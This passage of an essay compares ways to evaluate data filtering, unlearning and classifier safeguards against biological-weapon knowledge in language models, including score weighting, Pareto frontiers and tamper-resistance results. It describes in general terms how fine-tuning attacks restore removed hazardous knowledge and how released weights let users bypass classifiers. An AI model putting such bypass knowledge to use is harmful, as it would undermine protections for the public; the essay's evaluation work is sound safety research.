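Che and colleagues also used the score to choose which results to publish in that table. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and reported the one with the highest score. A reader who would weight the score's components differently might have wanted a different checkpoint. They released the models, so that reader can choose again.

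Ma and colleagues estimate Dynascore's exchange rates from the models on the leaderboard. They sort the models by accuracy, then for each neighbouring pair divide the difference in another measure, such as memory saved, by the difference in accuracy. The exchange rate is the average of these ratios, ignoring minus signs. If models save 0.5 gigabytes for each point of accuracy they give up, saving one gigabyte is worth two points of accuracy.

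The combined score gives accuracy half the weight by default and divides the rest among the other measures. Equal weights would favour useless models that need almost no memory. A combined score for filtering has the same weakness, because a model that has learned nothing has the largest possible safety gain.

The exchange rate can change whenever someone adds a model. Applying the method to the four *Deep Ignorance* filters, with safety gain in place of accuracy, gives ratios of 3.4, 7.6 and 1.6 MMLU points per point of safety gain. Their average is 4.2, so one MMLU point is worth 0.24 points of safety gain, and with equal weights the all-blocklist filter ranks first. Including the unfiltered model adds a fourth ratio, 0.2, which raises the value of an MMLU point to 0.31 and moves the mixed filter into first place, although neither filter's results have changed.

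The ratio of 7.6 also comes from two filters whose safety gains differ by only 0.12 points, far less than the noise. Ma and colleagues ignore differences in accuracy below a tiny threshold to avoid dividing by zero, and acknowledge that changing the threshold can change the ranking. They describe the estimated rates as a starting point for users to adjust. On their sentiment leaderboard, moving some weight to speed and memory raised a simple model from last place to third, although it was 20 points less accurate than the model it displaced.

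Estimated rates have a deeper problem when the subject is safety. They reflect the trade-offs developers have made so far, so if developers have given too little weight to biological risk, a score based on those rates will also underweight it.

### What adjacent knowledge is worth

Jerry Wei, who has worked on alignment and safeguards at Anthropic since April 2024 (*Jerry Wei Research Resume*), explained in a post on X why the company decided against filtering as its main protection against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only very specific information had relatively small effects on dangerous capabilities, and broader filters had mixed results. Going further would probably have meant removing a wide range of biology and chemistry, and he wasn't sure the reduction in risk would outweigh the loss to beneficial science.

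Wei preferred classifiers that screen a deployed model's inputs and outputs. These also have a capability cost, in the form of refused requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an updated version increased refusal rates by 0.38% and needed moderate additional compute. A refusal rate and an MMLU score have no common scale, so comparing classifiers with data filtering requires another exchange rate. Classifiers also offer little protection once a developer has released a model's weights, because users can run the model without the classifiers.

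Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, replied that the community needed more evidence. He asked how much dangerous capability Anthropic's filters had removed, how much adjacent knowledge the models had lost relative to an unfiltered baseline, and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed text with benign biology. In his experience, doing so prevents most of the loss of adjacent knowledge.

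He also questioned how many people need the lost knowledge. Perhaps only a small group of scientists benefit from it, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. A developer could then give more than 99% of users a filtered model that is useful up to about the first year of a PhD. It could continue training a second copy on the removed text and offer that copy to registered specialists.

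Wei and O'Brien disagree partly about facts and partly about values. Wei's claim that narrow filters achieve little is a factual one about where the frontier lies. It is compatible with the experiment by Chen and colleagues, whose filter lowered accuracy on CBRN questions by only 2.9 points. His doubt about whether broad filters are worthwhile depends on how much capability loss a given safety gain justifies. A published frontier would settle much of the factual question and let readers make that value judgment for themselves. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic found a bad trade-off or put a high value on biology.

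The value of adjacent knowledge also depends on how much each question matters, not just on how many users ask it. Suppose 1% of a model's questions come from specialists, and a filter lowers the model's score on those questions by 20 points without affecting the rest. The average loss is 0.2 points if every question counts equally. If a specialist's question counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, because it might contribute to a vaccine, the weighted average loss is about 10 points. O'Brien's proposal avoids much of the dispute over weights by giving specialists a different model.

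### More than two axes

A frontier for open-weight models needs at least one more axis, because anyone can fine-tune these models to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, warned that filtering alone is insufficient for them, since attackers can also put the relevant documents in a prompt. He worried that *Deep Ignorance* had given too optimistic a picture. A graph that shows safety only before an attack could also make filtering look more effective than it is.

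Adding measures soon puts nearly every filter on the frontier. If 20 filters had random, unrelated results, about 4 of them would be on the frontier with two measures, 7 with three, 11 with four and 14 with five. Safety and capability often conflict, which would raise these numbers further. In *Deep Ignorance*, all four filters are on the frontier if each of the two safety tests and four capability tests counts as its own measure.

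Che and colleagues' results show the same effect with a measure of tamper resistance. The table gives accuracies and utility in percent. "After tampering" is WMDP-Bio accuracy after the most effective attack that modified the model itself. The original model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio and about 65% on utility.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | After tampering | Utility | Undominated without tampering? | Undominated with tampering? |
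|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 24 | 71 | 62.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 67 | 27.5 | No | Yes |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 66 | 64.3 | Yes | Yes |
| RMU | 26 | 57 | 59.3 | No | Yes |
| TAR | 28 | 36 | 27.3 | No | Yes |
| RepNoise | 29 | 65 | 59.5 | No | Yes |
| PB&J | 31 | 64 | 64.8 | Yes | Yes |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 64 | 60.3 | No | No |

The third measure increases the number of undominated methods from three to seven. It shows that RMU and TAR resist tampering better than the others. But it also puts gradient difference and RepNoise back on the frontier. Gradient difference ruined the model's fluency and offers little resistance to tampering, and RMU fails to dominate RepNoise only because RepNoise's utility is about a quarter of a point higher.

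A capability floor removes the useless methods. For example, requiring utility above 55% excludes gradient difference and TAR. The developer can then set a limit on one of the remaining measures and plot the others on an ordinary two-axis graph. Requiring WMDP-Bio accuracy of no more than 65% after tampering leaves RMU, RepNoise and PB&J on the frontier. A developer who keeps the weights private might instead ignore tampering and choose among ELM, representation rerouting and PB&J.

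Developers should set the limit on accuracy after tampering according to the threat, not the results. If a developer allowed at most 40% accuracy, only TAR would meet the limit, but TAR fails the utility floor. None of the eight methods would then be acceptable, and a ranking would not show that.

For filters, a developer could draw a separate graph for each length of attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on hazardous text for up to 10,000 steps. The graphs could plot safety gain against loss of biology capability before any attack, after 1,000 steps and after 10,000, using the same filters and the same scale in all three. Readers could then see which filters stay on the frontier as the attack gets longer, and compare them at the attack length they consider realistic.
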